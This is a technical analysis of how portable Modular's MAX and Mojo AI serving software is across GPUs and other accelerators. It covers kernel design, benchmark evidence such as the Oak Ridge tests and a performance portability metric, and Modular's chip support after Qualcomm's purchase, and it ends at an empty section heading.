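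MAX's server, `max serve`, groups incoming requests into batches. A language model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all of the model's weights for each one. An H100 takes about 18 milliseconds to read the 60 GB of weights in Gemma 4 31B. If the server combines requests from 32 users, the chip produces 32 tokens each time it reads the weights, instead of one, and the step takes only slightly longer.

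Batch size also affects which kernel is best. The Cloud AI 100's matrix unit needs its data packed in a special order, and rearranging it takes time. For a single request, it is faster to skip that step and use the chip's vector unit, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. The matrix unit is faster for larger batches. Reyes and colleagues set MAX to switch between the two units at a point they chose by measuring kernels with different inputs. They did not have to change the model or the server to put Gemma 4 into service.

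In the talk *The Modular Platform* (Dakkak, 2026), Modular's chief scientist described the company's serving product as a single software package for Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and CPUs.

### Writing kernels instead of calling vendors' libraries

The more common way to support several chips is to call a different library for each vendor's chips. For a matrix multiplication, PyTorch calls cuBLAS on an Nvidia GPU and AMD's equivalent library on an AMD one. The developer's Python code stays the same, and the vendors' engineers have already tuned the libraries.

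But a vendor's library is usually already compiled to machine code, so PyTorch's compiler can't change it. The compiler can fuse a multiplication with the next operation only if the vendor offers that combination. Vendors offer the popular combinations, but a new operation has to wait for vendor support unless somebody writes a kernel for each chip. Dakkak argued that tools tied to one vendor's hardware make all the software built on them more complex.

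Modular supplies most of the kernels itself, as Mojo source that its compiler can specialise and combine. This is useful when a model contains something unusual. For example, the Chinese AI company MiniMax built its M3 model around its own form of sparse attention, which looks at only selected parts of a long text, and Modular wrote special kernels for it. In Mojo 1.2, Modular also rewrote more than 20 mathematical functions, such as tangents and logarithms, in Mojo. These used to come from the operating system's maths library, which GPU kernels can't call. They now run on both CPUs and GPUs, though Linuxiac notes that the results may still vary slightly with the hardware.

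The drawback is that Modular has taken on the work of every vendor's library team. Each time Nvidia releases a GPU, Modular has to compete with the engineers who write cuBLAS, who probably learn about the design much earlier. Where a chipmaker already has an excellent library, calling it would be less work and might well be faster. *Mojo* (2025) compares four scientific programs in Mojo with versions in CUDA and AMD's HIP, and reports that Mojo was faster in some cases and slower in others. Modular's approach seems most valuable for chips with weak libraries and for models that need operations nobody has tuned yet.

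### What remains specific to each chip

For heavy operations such as matrix multiplication and attention, Modular's engineers write kernels for the target chip using functions that only that chip has, and reuse existing code where they can. The Cloud AI 100 needed a new matrix kernel, a new attention kernel and a separate kernel for small batches, according to a post by Reyes and colleagues. They also say in the post that developers will have to rewrite "none" of their stack when a new accelerator arrives. This is about right for a company that only wants to run a model MAX already supports, but clearly wrong for people who write kernels.

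Some of the differences also affected the model itself. The first model the team ran on the chip was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The Python code that starts it is the same for every accelerator, but the team also made a variant of the model for the Cloud AI 100, with the operations in each layer fused by hand. This was part of three weeks of tuning that took GPT-2 from slower than Qualcomm's existing PyTorch version to several times faster.

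Modular does the rewriting once and all of its users share the result, as Nvidia's library teams do for Nvidia's customers. Modular's advantage is that its engineers can reuse the compiler, the server, the model definitions and much of the kernel code across chips, so each new chip should take less work than if it were supported separately.

It is hard to say how long that advantage will last. Modular's team now uses AI agents to optimise kernels and bring models over to MAX. If agents become good enough at writing kernels for any chip, sharing kernel source will save less labour. The shared server and test tools would still be useful, perhaps more so, because the new code would need checking.

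Modular's software also runs on top of each vendor's own. On the Cloud AI 100, Qualcomm's interface for launching kernels requires a kernel's inputs as a single list of memory addresses, while Mojo kernels take separate, typed inputs. The team wrote the conversion in Mojo rather than adding a step to the compiler, which would have been the usual solution. They used compile-time reflection, a feature that lets a program examine a function's inputs during compilation.

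Delays in communication between chips were harder to avoid, because Qualcomm's communication library, QCCL, routes its instructions through the host computer's CPU. Mixture-of-experts models are often run with different sub-networks on different chips, but that depends on fast exchanges between chips, so Reyes and colleagues split every sub-network across all four chips instead. They plan to add the other method once QCCL improves. A chipmaker with poor drivers will get disappointing results from Modular's stack however good the compiler is.

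The team overcame these problems with regular help from Qualcomm's engineers, who explained hardware details and fixed faults in the interface. Qualcomm had good reason to help, but a rival chipmaker may be slower to share such information.

### Chips that don't use GPU threads

Each Cloud AI 100 chip has 16 cores that run a few threads each, whereas a GPU runs thousands of threads. A single instruction in the vector unit operates on many numbers at once. The program has to copy data into the fast memory and back out again, because the chip has no GPU-style memory system that fetches data automatically.

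The difference shows up even in a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. In the GPU version on Mojo's front page, each thread works out its index, checks that it isn't past the end of the lists, and adds one pair, so the GPU runs a million threads to add a million pairs. In Reyes and colleagues' version for the Cloud AI 100, each thread receives a long stretch of the lists and loops through it. Both versions are a few lines of Mojo, but neither suits the other's chip.

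For simple operations, Modular's engineers separate the calculation from the schedule, which is the order in which a chip works through the data and how it divides the work. They chose this over making the Cloud AI 100 imitate GPU threads. They sort operations into patterns, such as a map, which applies a function to every number, or a reduction, which combines many numbers into one. A developer supplies the calculation, for example "add a and b", and each chip has its own schedule for the pattern. The same calculation can then run on a GPU and on a chip with no GPU threads. The engineers still write heavy kernels for each particular chip.

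They also had to adapt the DeviceContext. GPU programs launch work as a grid of thread blocks, but Qualcomm's interface requires a core count and a thread count. It also accepts only one queue of work, while GPUs accept several. Reyes and colleagues say these adaptations left the DeviceContext fundamentally unchanged. A more general version is on the way and should let chipmakers do more of the bring-up themselves.

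Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are different again. AWS describes Trainium as having a small number of powerful cores, each with four engines: one multiplies matrices, one handles operations on several inputs, one applies functions to individual numbers, and one does more general work. A fast kernel has to keep these engines busy with different work at once, so dividing the work equally among identical threads helps little. For TPUs, Google relies mainly on its XLA compiler, which fuses a model's operations for the chip's matrix and vector units. Google Cloud recommends adding handwritten kernels in Pallas, Google's own kernel language, where a model needs the highest speed. MAX similarly divides the work between a graph compiler and specialised kernels, so TPUs should suit it better than their hardware suggests.

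Modular's staff had long expected to support such chips. In a forum thread, *Optimization for TPU (Cloud)*, they told a user that the stack was meant to work with any accelerator and that several of them had worked on TPU software. In August, Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026) announced support for Trainium and TPUs, using the same language, modelling interface and server as on GPUs, but this support was not yet in production. Engineers at another company, HTEC, did most of the TPU work in a few months. The announcement doesn't explain how Mojo code maps onto Trainium's four engines or the TPU's units. The separation of calculation from schedule should carry over, but fast matrix and attention kernels will very likely need new code, as they did for Qualcomm.

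### Mojo 1.0 and its successors

Modular released Mojo 1.0 on 11 August 2026, about three years after the language's first release. Until then, frequent changes to Mojo had made it hard for outside developers to maintain large projects. Modular (2026) promised that changes during the 1.x series would mostly be additions, but it reserved the right to make breaking changes with care.

Modular's firm promise of stability covers a fairly small part of Mojo. According to Mojo's release notes, Modular will mark functions in the standard library as stable one at a time, starting with a deliberately short list. It commits only to not removing marked functions or changing them in a way that breaks existing source code. At its conference a week later, Modular went further, telling developers that the code they write today "won't break out from under you". OpenNET reports that Mojo 1.2 has already dropped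 two types for editing text in place, so programs that used them will need changes.

Modular's *The path to Mojo 1.0* (2025) describes a larger break in the future, when Mojo 2.0 will not accept all 1.x code. Modular intends its compiler to support both versions, so developers can convert a project one package at a time. It wants to avoid repeating Python's move from version 2 to version 3, which split Python's users for years.

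Version 1.0 lacked several features that programmers expect in a general-purpose language. The main ones were pattern matching, which chooses what to do based on the form of a value, and robust support for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something such as a network reply. Programmers also couldn't mark parts of a data structure as private, and Modular expects that adding this will break existing code.

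Mojo 1.1 followed in September with few new language features. Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.1 Programming Language Opens Its Compiler to External Contributions* (2026) treats the new policy on outside contributions as the release's main change. Mojo 1.2 added pattern matching in late October. Asynchronous programming is still unfinished, and in 1.2 Modular renamed the keywords `async` and `await` to `__async` and `__await` to mark them as experimental. The old names still work but produce a warning.

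These gaps matter less for kernels than for other software. A kernel rarely has to wait for a network, and Modular put kernels ahead of general systems programming in its plans for 1.0. The limits of the stability promise matter more to kernel authors. The stability marks in the release notes apply to Mojo's standard library, but with 1.0 Modular moved some of that library's functions for programming accelerators into a separate package named `max`, and it now supplies the layout tools with MAX instead of with Mojo. The marks therefore seem to leave out much of what a portable GPU kernel uses.

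## How portable the code is in practice

Functional portability means that the same source code runs correctly on different chips. Performance portability means that it also runs at close to the best speed each chip allows. Modular has shown functional portability on several kinds of chip, but there is much less evidence of performance portability.

Code can work on a chip and still run much slower than the chip allows. Reyes and colleagues' first version of GPT-2 for Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 worked, but it was about 1.6 times slower than the existing PyTorch version. After three weeks of tuning, it ran at 6.7 times the PyTorch version's speed, more than ten times as fast as the first version.

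Functional portability is fairly easy to test because the right answers are the same on every chip. When Google released its Gemma 4 models on 2 April 2026, Modular's *Day Zero Launch* (2026) gave MAX's scores on Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the scores were 84.7% on the B200 and 84.9% on the MI355. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they were 95.9% and 94.4%. The GSM8K gap may be worth checking, but it could easily be chance, and the model clearly works on both chips. Speed is harder to judge because the tester has to decide what counts as fast on each chip.

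### A score for performance portability

Three researchers at Intel proposed a way to put a number on it. Pennycook, Sewall and Lee (2016), in *A Metric for Performance Portability*, start with a program's efficiency on each chip, which is its speed divided by a reference speed for that chip. The score is the harmonic mean of the efficiencies. If the program fails on any chip in the set, the score is zero. For n chips with efficiencies e₁ to eₙ:

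score = n ÷ (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ)

In an invented example, a kernel reaches 90% of the best known speed on an H100, 80% on an MI300X and 40% on a TPU. Its score is the harmonic mean, 3 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.4), or 62%, while the ordinary average is 70%. If the best kernel for each chip finished a job in one hour, this kernel would take 1.11 hours on the H100, 1.25 on the MI300X and 2.5 on the TPU, for a total of 4.86 hours instead of three. The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average because it gives more weight to the TPU, where the kernel spends more than half of that time.

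If we add a Trainium chip, which can't run the kernel at all, the score drops from 62% to zero, whereas the ordinary average would only drop to 52.5%. The penalty is harsh because Pennycook and colleagues wanted to stop people from hiding unsupported chips behind good results elsewhere. A developer who never plans to use Trainium can reasonably leave it out of the calculation.

### Why the chips and the baseline matter

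Leaving out the TPU as well raises the example's score from 62% to 85%. The kernel is the same, so the score means little without the list of chips. Pennycook and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored eight versions of a memory benchmark. The original version scored highest, at 96%, but it ran on fewer kinds of chip than the others.

The choice of reference speed matters just as much. It can be the chip's theoretical peak or the best speed anyone has achieved for the same task. In a constructed example, Pennycook and colleagues give one program a score of 13% against the peak and 71% against the best known speeds, on the same three platforms. Even an excellent program often can't reach the peak. The best known speed is more realistic, but it depends on how hard people have tried to make that task run fast.

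That is a real problem on AMD's GPUs, where the existing software can be weak. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for writing AMD kernels. On one of the attention calculations used in training, AMD's own library reached only 30% of the fastest kernel's speed on an MI355X. A portable kernel that matched the library would have scored 100% before somebody wrote the faster kernel, and 30% afterwards.

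The score also doesn't measure how much source code the chips share. *A Performance-Portable SYCL Implementation of CRK-HACC for Exascale* (2023) points out that a program with a separate code path for each chip loses no points. Two programs with no code in common could score 100%. That is fine for a MAX customer who only wants models to run fast, but someone who writes and maintains the kernels also needs to know how much of the code is common to all chips.

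### The Oak Ridge tests

The most detailed independent test of Mojo on GPUs is in *Mojo*, the 2025 study by Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They wrote four scientific programs in Mojo and ran the same GPU code on an Nvidia H100, where they compared it with CUDA, and on an AMD MI300A, where they compared it with HIP, AMD's similar language. They ran each program at least 100 times, discarded the first step of each run, and did not tune the Mojo code further.

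Two of the programs spend most of their time moving data. The seven-point stencil updates each cell of a 3D grid from its neighbours, as in a simulation of spreading heat. BabelStream performs simple operations on long lists of numbers. The other two do more arithmetic. miniBUDE estimates how well a drug molecule fits a protein, and Hartree-Fock approximates the behaviour of electrons in groups of atoms.

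The table gives Mojo's speed as a percentage of the vendor version's. The last column applies Pennycook and colleagues' formula to these figures, counting anything above 100% as 100% because Mojo's version is then the fastest known.

| Program | H100, against CUDA | MI300A, against HIP | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stencil, 32-bit numbers | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| Stencil, 64-bit numbers | 87% | 100% | 93% |
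| BabelStream, four simple operations | 101–102% | 100% | 100% |
| BabelStream, dot product | 78% | 100% | 88% |
| miniBUDE, groups of 8 threads | 82% | 38% | 52% |
| miniBUDE, groups of 64 threads | 59% | 38% | 46% |
| Hartree-Fock, 256 atoms | 252% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Mojo did well on the programs that mostly move data. Memory limits their speed, so small weaknesses in the compiled code often have little effect. They can still slow a program, though. In the stencil, Mojo used 24 registers (a thread's fastest storage) where CUDA used 21, and Godoy and colleagues attribute the performance gap on the H100 to this difference.

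The dot product is the clearest case of single-source code running slower. The CUDA version divides the work according to the number of processors on the particular Nvidia GPU. Godoy and colleagues deliberately kept the Mojo version portable, and it was 22% slower than the CUDA version on the H100. A Mojo programmer could probably recover much of that speed with a separate branch for Nvidia, but then the two chips would share less code.

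Part of the gap in miniBUDE comes from fast-math, an option that lets a compiler take shortcuts that slightly change the results of arithmetic. Mojo lacked this option, which CUDA and HIP had. On the H100, Mojo's speed mostly fell between CUDA's speeds with and without fast-math. On the MI300A, Mojo was slower than HIP even when HIP ran without fast-math, so the missing option doesn't explain the whole gap there.

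The Hartree-Fock results are strangely inconsistent. The program relies on atomic operations, in which threads take turns to update a shared number. On the H100, Mojo took 187 milliseconds with 256 atoms, against 472 for CUDA, but with 1,024 atoms it was about 56 times slower than CUDA. On the MI300A, Mojo took 25 seconds with 256 atoms, against 0.18 seconds for HIP. Godoy and colleagues suspect that they hit an unusual fault in Mojo on AMD.

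The paper gives Hartree-Fock a portability score of 0.92, using an ordinary average, but warns that this can mislead because a gain on one vendor's chip cancels out a loss on the other's. The harmonic mean, 0.014, describes the result much better, because the program is almost unusable on one of the two chips.

The study used a development build of Mojo from June 2025, the month Modular announced support for AMD's MI300 GPUs, and Mojo has changed a lot since then. None of the four programs is an AI kernel, and none uses the matrix units that perform most of the computation in a language model.

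### An attention kernel on AMD

Hu and colleagues' paper also reports a smaller test that is closer to what Modular sells. On 6 November 2025, Hu and colleagues ran the attention benchmark from Modular's repository on an MI355X, using a recent development build. Mojo's kernel ran at 50% of the speed of the fastest kernels for that chip.

They attribute the loss to bank conflicts. A GPU divides its shared memory into banks that can work at the same time, but threads that need different data from the same bank have to take turns. Programmers avoid this by rearranging the data. On Nvidia's GPUs, one rearrangement works for every size of matrix instruction because all the sizes are built from the same small block. AMD's matrix instructions each have their own layout, and the order in which threads access memory also varies by instruction. Hu and colleagues had to work out that order by experiment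 because AMD's manual doesn't give it.

This result comes from testing one kernel on one day. Hu and colleagues were presenting a rival to Mojo, and four of the nine authors were from AMD. But they published the command they used, so others can repeat the test. Triton, another portable language, also performed poorly. Their matrix multiplication was up to three times as fast as one written in Triton.

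A slow attention kernel slows the whole model by less than it slows attention. If attention takes a fifth of the time with the best kernel, a kernel half as fast makes the whole job take 20% longer, so the model runs at 83% of its best speed. The loss grows with very long texts because attention takes a larger share of the time.

Hu and colleagues also found a more general obstacle to sharing kernels. On the MI355X, matrix multiplication reached only about 80% of the best speed when separate threads loaded and multiplied the data, as in the fastest Nvidia kernels. AMD's chip gives every group of threads a fixed share of the registers, so the loading threads hold registers that the multiplying threads could use. Other ways of scheduling the work reached full speed. Working with tiles therefore carried over from Nvidia to AMD, but the schedule had to change.

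Modular was working on the same problem in 2026. In an April post, it described kernels in which chip-specific components load the data and do the arithmetic, while the logic that combines them stays the same. It also planned a single kernel structure for AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's A100 and H100, based on the Nvidia pattern of using separate threads for loading and multiplying. It expected this structure to be "suboptimal at first". Hu and colleagues' result suggests that most of the lost performance would be on the AMD chip.

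A June 2026 paper on financial software, also titled *Mojo*, gives a more favourable estimate, with the language performing within 10% to 20% of hand-tuned C++ or CUDA. But its performance chart is calibrated from earlier benchmarks, including several of Modular's, so it is weak evidence of whether newer versions of Mojo have closed the performance gaps on AMD hardware.

### Modular's own serving results

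Modular's clearest comparison with a competitor is for Gemma 4 on Nvidia's B200. In its April 2026 launch post, Modular reported 15% higher throughput (total tokens processed per second across all users) than vLLM. Modular didn't specify which Gemma 4 model it tested, how long the prompts were or how many requests ran at once, and any of these could change the result. The comparison dates from the day the model came out and used a pre-release build of vLLM, so both engines have probably improved since.

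The post's title claims the "fastest performance" on both Nvidia and AMD, but the post gives only accuracy scores for the MI355. The 15% is decent evidence that MAX is a good engine on a B200. If MAX also matched or beat the best engine on the MI355, that would be evidence of performance portability. The test would be easy to arrange, since vLLM runs Gemma 4 on Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs and on Google's TPUs.

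Modular has also advertised savings on AMD hardware. Its *Request a demo* page, from about the same time, offers "60-70% lower cost with MI355x and MAX" but doesn't specify the model or the system used for comparison. Most of that saving could come from AMD's prices.

Reyes and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Gemma 4's performance on the Cloud AI 100 was "on par" with that of Qualcomm's existing software, but gave no figures. They had also checked that the 31B model's output matched a reference version. Matching the vendor's software is respectable for a new port, but it may be a low bar, as it was for GPT-2.

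### The MiniMax deployment

Modular's largest public deployment is for MiniMax. In August 2026, Modular announced that Modular Cloud was serving MiniMax's M3 model on a dedicated deployment at "billions of tokens per minute". In a statement on Modular's website, MiniMax's co-founder praised the performance and the cost per token. Neither source includes the response time, the cost or the type of chip.

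M3's sparse attention and its limit of a million tokens make it hard to serve. For each query (a token's request for earlier information), a quick scoring step selects the most relevant blocks of 128 tokens. A kernel that handled queries one at a time would repeatedly load the blocks that many queries need from main memory. Modular's *Day Zero* (2026) describes a kernel that instead groups the queries by the block they need, loads each block once, and merges the partial results at the end. The post also mentions speedups of 9.7 times for reading a prompt and 15.6 times for writing the answer, but these compare M3's attention with ordinary full attention. They come from MiniMax's design, so any good implementation should get much of the benefit.

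Together AI, like Modular, serves M3 for MiniMax. *Serving MiniMax M3 for efficient inference* describes Together AI's production service, which also uses a block-by-block attention kernel, and reports throughput gains of 81% to 125% from Together AI's optimisations. These figures don't directly compare the service with Modular's, but other software can clearly handle M3 at scale.

The deployment is strong evidence that MAX is reliable enough for heavy commercial use and that Modular's engineers can support a difficult new model quickly. But developers can learn very little about portability from it, because all of M3's traffic could be running on one type of GPU, even though Modular Cloud uses both Nvidia and AMD GPUs in production.

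A useful comparison between chips looks more like the one in SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · Chip comparison*, from a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware. Larger batches raise a chip's total output but make each user wait longer, so SemiAnalysis compares chips at the same speed per user. These are its 2026 figures for M3 with 4-bit numbers on a coding workload:

| Speed per user | B200, tokens per second per chip | MI355X, tokens per second per chip | B200, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens |
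|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 tokens per second | 30,367 | 18,685 | $0.016 | $0.022 |
| 368 tokens per second | 20,601 | 9,418 | $0.023 | $0.044 |

The MI355X delivers 62% of the B200's output at the lower speed and 46% at the higher one. Hu and colleagues list the same memory bandwidth for both chips and a slightly higher peak speed for 4-bit arithmetic on the MI355X, so on paper it should do better. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to software, though the connections between chips may also matter. If MAX could close the gap, owners of AMD GPUs would benefit a lot.

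But MAX isn't in the comparison. SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on B200*, which covers tests from June to October 2026, compares vLLM on its own, vLLM with Nvidia's Dynamo software, and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. For the older M2.7 model on AMD, SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M2.7 on MI355X* lists ATOM and two forms of vLLM.

### What the public rankings measure

Modular also cites rankings of hosted services. For some months before Modular Cloud opened to the public in August 2026, it handled requests under the name ModelRun through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many competing hosts. Modular wrote that ModelRun consistently ranked at or near the top for response time and throughput, and that results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis agreed. It gave no figures and didn't name the models, chips or competitors for either set of rankings, so readers can't check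 how large any lead was.

Artificial Analysis' *Modular* page ranks eight models that Modular hosts against each other. Its "#1" labels can help a Modular customer choose a model, but they don't compare Modular with other hosts. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has the shortest time per task of the eight, at 4.2 minutes with reasoning switched off. The page lists this model in NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit number format, which suggests that it runs on Nvidia GPUs.

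Even a proper ranking of hosts would be weak evidence about portable code. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, its tests measure what customers experience, not the most a hardware platform can do. A host can be fast because of good software, faster chips, or fewer customers sharing each chip. Cerebras advertises 1,851 output tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, and much of that speed comes from its chips, which are each the size of a whole silicon wafer.

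Rankings are most useful when many hosts serve the same model. Comparing the speeds of different models is less reliable because Artificial Analysis counts tokens with each model's own tokenizer, and one model may need more tokens than another for the same sentence.

### The chips without comparable results

The largest gap in the evidence is for chips other than GPUs. When Modular announced support for Trainium and TPUs in August 2026, it claimed that adding a chip now took less than a tenth of the engineering work, but it published no speeds for either. The AI 200, from Qualcomm's newer Dragonfly line, could run GPT-2 by then, but Reyes and colleagues didn't report how fast. Nobody can yet calculate a meaningful performance portability score for the full range of chips that Modular advertises.

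Good baselines exist for some of these chips. A tester could compare MAX with vLLM or Google's TorchTPU on a TPU, and with Amazon's TorchNeuron on Trainium. A convincing test would run one model on one release of MAX, use the same number format where the chips allow it, and compare MAX with the best other engine on each chip. It should also report how much of the kernel code is specific to each chip, since the score doesn't measure that.

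Outsiders can already test the code's portability on GPUs, because Modular published the source of MAX in October 2026, including the parts for Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips. It planned to release the code for TPUs and Qualcomm's Dragonfly "in the coming months", so independent tests on those chips will probably come later.

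## Which chips the stack supports since the purchase

Modular has kept improving its software for the Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips it supported before the purchase. It has also added early support for Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU and two families of Qualcomm accelerators. Modular apparently had not offered a production service on any of these four by early November 2026.

### Five degrees of support

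Companies say that they "support" a chip when they mean anything from a plan to a service with paying customers. These terms separate the cases:

- Announced: the company has promised support but shown nothing running.
- Bring-up: engineers can run some programs on the chip, but outsiders can't use it yet.
- Available to developers: anyone who has the chip can download the software and run it.
- Tuned: engineers have optimised kernels for the chip.
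- In production: the chip handles customers' everyday requests.

A chip doesn't always pass through these stages in order. For example, engineers had already tuned kernels for Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 when Modular first announced support for it.

| Chips | Before the deal (24 June 2026) | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Tuned, and serving models (May 2026) | In production (August 2026) |
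| AMD GPUs | Tuned, and serving models (May 2026) | In production (August 2026) |
| Apple GPUs | Available; M3 and newer ran most models (June 2026) | Available from M1 to M5, tuned mainly for M5 (August 2026) |
| CPUs | Available, and serving models (May 2026) | Available (October 2026) |
| AWS Trainium | No known support | Bring-up (August 2026) |
| Google TPUs | A stated aim, without a date | Bring-up (August 2026) |
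| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 | Very probably in bring-up | Tuned, with some serving in Modular Cloud, but not in production (August 2026) |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly | No known support | Bring-up; the AI 200 runs GPT-2 (August 2026) |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon | No known support | Announced, and work has begun (September 2026) |

The May entries come from Dakkak's slides, which listed model serving on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and CPUs. Modular had announced tuned support for Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X in September 2025. At that time, support for Apple's GPUs was limited to programming them in Mojo. Modular's *MAX 26.4 / Mojo 1.0.0b2*, released six days before the deal became public, extended model serving to almost all compatible models on Apple's M3 and newer chips.

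The change for Nvidia and AMD is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Modular Cloud had been serving requests from OpenRouter's users for some months before August, so support for at least one of the two vendors' chips was very likely in production before the deal.

The table omits Intel, although NAND Research listed it among the supported chipmakers in June. NAND Research probably meant Intel's CPUs. The longer list in its *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) includes Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, both small desktop machines for AI work, but no Intel GPU.

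Modular used to add accelerators more slowly. In the forum thread *Optimization for TPU (Cloud)*, its staff described picking individual architectures and getting each one right before moving to the next. In August 2026, it announced four new accelerator platforms on one day, all of them unlike GPUs. Customers now have a wider choice, but Modular has much more unfinished work than before.

### The promise to support Qualcomm's rivals

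At its conference on 18 August, three weeks after the purchase closed, Modular promised to continue "supporting and optimizing for" a broad range of hardware, including chips that compete directly with Qualcomm's. Neither Modular nor Qualcomm had been this explicit at the closing. But Modular didn't commit to any particular chip, deadline or amount of work, so a few bug fixes a year would arguably satisfy the promise. A more useful standard is whether a rival's new chip gets tuned kernels about as soon as it would have if Modular had stayed independent.

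Modular's earlier record with AMD gives a rough idea of how soon that is. AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, and Modular announced support for that series 18 months later. Support for the MI355X came only about three months after its launch in June 2025. Three months is the better guide, because Modular first had to learn to support AMD's data-centre GPUs when it worked on the MI300X.

Modular's first release after the purchase was version 26.5, on 11 August. The previous version came out just before the deal became public, so Modular's engineers did most of the work on 26.5 knowing that Qualcomm would own the company, although they had probably planned much of it earlier. The release notes, *MAX v26.5*, show that Modular kept up substantial work on rival chips. The kernels section alone has 14 entries for AMD GPUs, seven for Apple's and more than 20 for Nvidia's. These counts are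 a crude measure, since an entry may be a rewritten kernel or a one-line correction.

Some of the AMD changes closed gaps with Nvidia. Large services often use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers, so they have to move the key-value cache between the two. Modular's software for this had only worked on Nvidia GPUs, and 26.5 made it work on AMD's. Modular also fixed support for AMD's older MI250X, which the compiler had rejected as unknown after adding a stray letter to the chip's internal name. For the MI355X, Modular combined several steps in models that use a 4-bit number format, which raised one mixture-of-experts model's throughput by 37%.

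AMD's customers still get some features later than Nvidia's. A memory manager that keeps free memory from fragmenting became the default on Nvidia GPUs in 26.5, but has to be switched on manually on AMD's MI300 series. A new component that moves the key-value cache to ordinary memory or disk works only with CUDA. Modular also turned off one of its attention kernels on AMD because a timing fault produced invalid numbers. These differences favour Nvidia, so they don't suggest that Qualcomm has steered the work towards its own chips.

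Version 26.5 also lays groundwork for chips other than GPUs. Code that adds support for a new accelerator can now define its own kinds of memory. This suits chips like the Cloud AI 100, where programs must explicitly copy data into fast memory. The release notes don't mention Trainium, TPUs or any Qualcomm accelerator, though Modular announced support for all of them a week later.

Releases have come faster since then. According to Modular's *MAX releases*, new versions came six or seven weeks apart in the first half of 2026. Going by the dates in Plushcap's *Modular Blog*, an index of the company's posts, version 26.5 took nearly eight weeks and the next two took about five weeks each. Modular presented 26.6 in September mainly as a release for outside compiler contributions, audio generation and more models, and 26.7 in October as the opening of MAX. Neither headline announces a new chip,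 though headlines leave out a lot of kernel work.

The only newly supported AMD or Nvidia chip in the 26.5 notes is an AMD processor in the Steam Deck, a handheld games console that went on sale in 2022. Its support is useful to hobbyists but is little evidence of how Modular will treat Qualcomm's competitors in the data centre. Nvidia's Rubin is a much better test. Nvidia completed CUDA's support for it in November 2026, so if Modular follows three months later, its support would arrive in early 2027.

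### How Modular added Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100

The Cloud AI 100 was the first non-GPU accelerator that Modular added to its stack. Reyes and colleagues describe the work in four stages.

The team first got the Mojo compiler and kernel launches working on the chip. It then used the graph compiler to generate and run a kernel for one simple operation. This tested the whole path from a model description to the chip before anyone tried a real model.

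The engineers turned to GPT-2 next. They wrote kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and the model's other operations, tested each one separately, and added them to the graph compiler one at a time. They had the model running in only a few days, before the three weeks of tuning. Meanwhile, other engineers were writing kernels for Google's much larger Gemma 4, using a test program that ran each kernel without the rest of the model.

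In the third stage, the team assembled Gemma 4 from those kernels and split it across the card's four chips. Attention was the hardest part of the kernel work. The team's attention kernel gives different threads different jobs so that it can load data and calculate at the same time, and it reads a key-value cache stored in separate blocks. Once the model was running, the team compressed its weights to a 6-bit format.

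The last stage is the best evidence that the earlier work was reusable. In about three weeks, the team added two features, each of which took a couple of days to enable and tune. One was speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the guesses are right, the user gets several tokens in roughly the time it takes to generate one. With three guesses, the large model handles four positions at a time instead of one, which is enough work to make the chip's matrix unit worth using.

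The other was the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token. It needed a kernel to choose the sub-networks for each token and another to run the chosen ones efficiently. The team reused most of the rest, including the attention kernel and the speculative decoding.

It is less clear how long this took. Reyes and colleagues say that they went from a working Mojo compiler to serving Gemma 4 "in under a quarter", but also that they went from the first Gemma 4 kernel to a live service in "under six months". The second period should be the shorter one, because nobody could have run a Gemma 4 kernel on the chip before Mojo worked there. Both statements can be true if six months is a very loose upper limit. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April, four and a half months before the post, which also suggests that the real figure is well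 below six months. Neither period includes all of the initial compiler work.

The team almost certainly started before Qualcomm announced the purchase. The post appeared only eight weeks after the announcement, and the GPT-2 tuning and the final features took six of those weeks. Support for the Cloud AI 100 therefore comes partly from Modular's time as an independent company, working with a chipmaker that wanted its help.

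Modular has since moved on to the Dragonfly AI 200. The chip already runs GPT-2, so work on it is near the end of the first two stages. It handles 8-bit and 16-bit formats that many current models use, so it should need less conversion than the Cloud AI 100. Support for Qualcomm's AI 250 and AI 300 is to follow.

### How HTEC added the TPU

HTEC, an engineering company that develops software for other businesses, did most of the TPU work. Modular says the work took a few months and "only a few engineers", with Modular's own staff in a supporting role. Its account doesn't mention Google. This suggests that a chip's maker doesn't have to take part, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a rival's chip on Modular's stack.

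Modular slightly overstates the result when it calls the project a "clear validation" of its idea that outsiders can extend the platform independently. Modular didn't open the Mojo compiler until 18 August, and it kept MAX's graph compiler and hardware support closed until October, so HTEC's engineers almost certainly had access to private code or relied on Modular's staff for the parts they couldn't see. A second project like HTEC's would be a better test of independence, because an outside team starting today could read much more of the code.

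Modular gave far less detail about the TPU than about the Cloud AI 100. It didn't specify the TPU generation, the models that ran on it or how many chips they used. HTEC may have reached something like the GPT-2 stage or gone well past it.

### The claim of a tenfold saving

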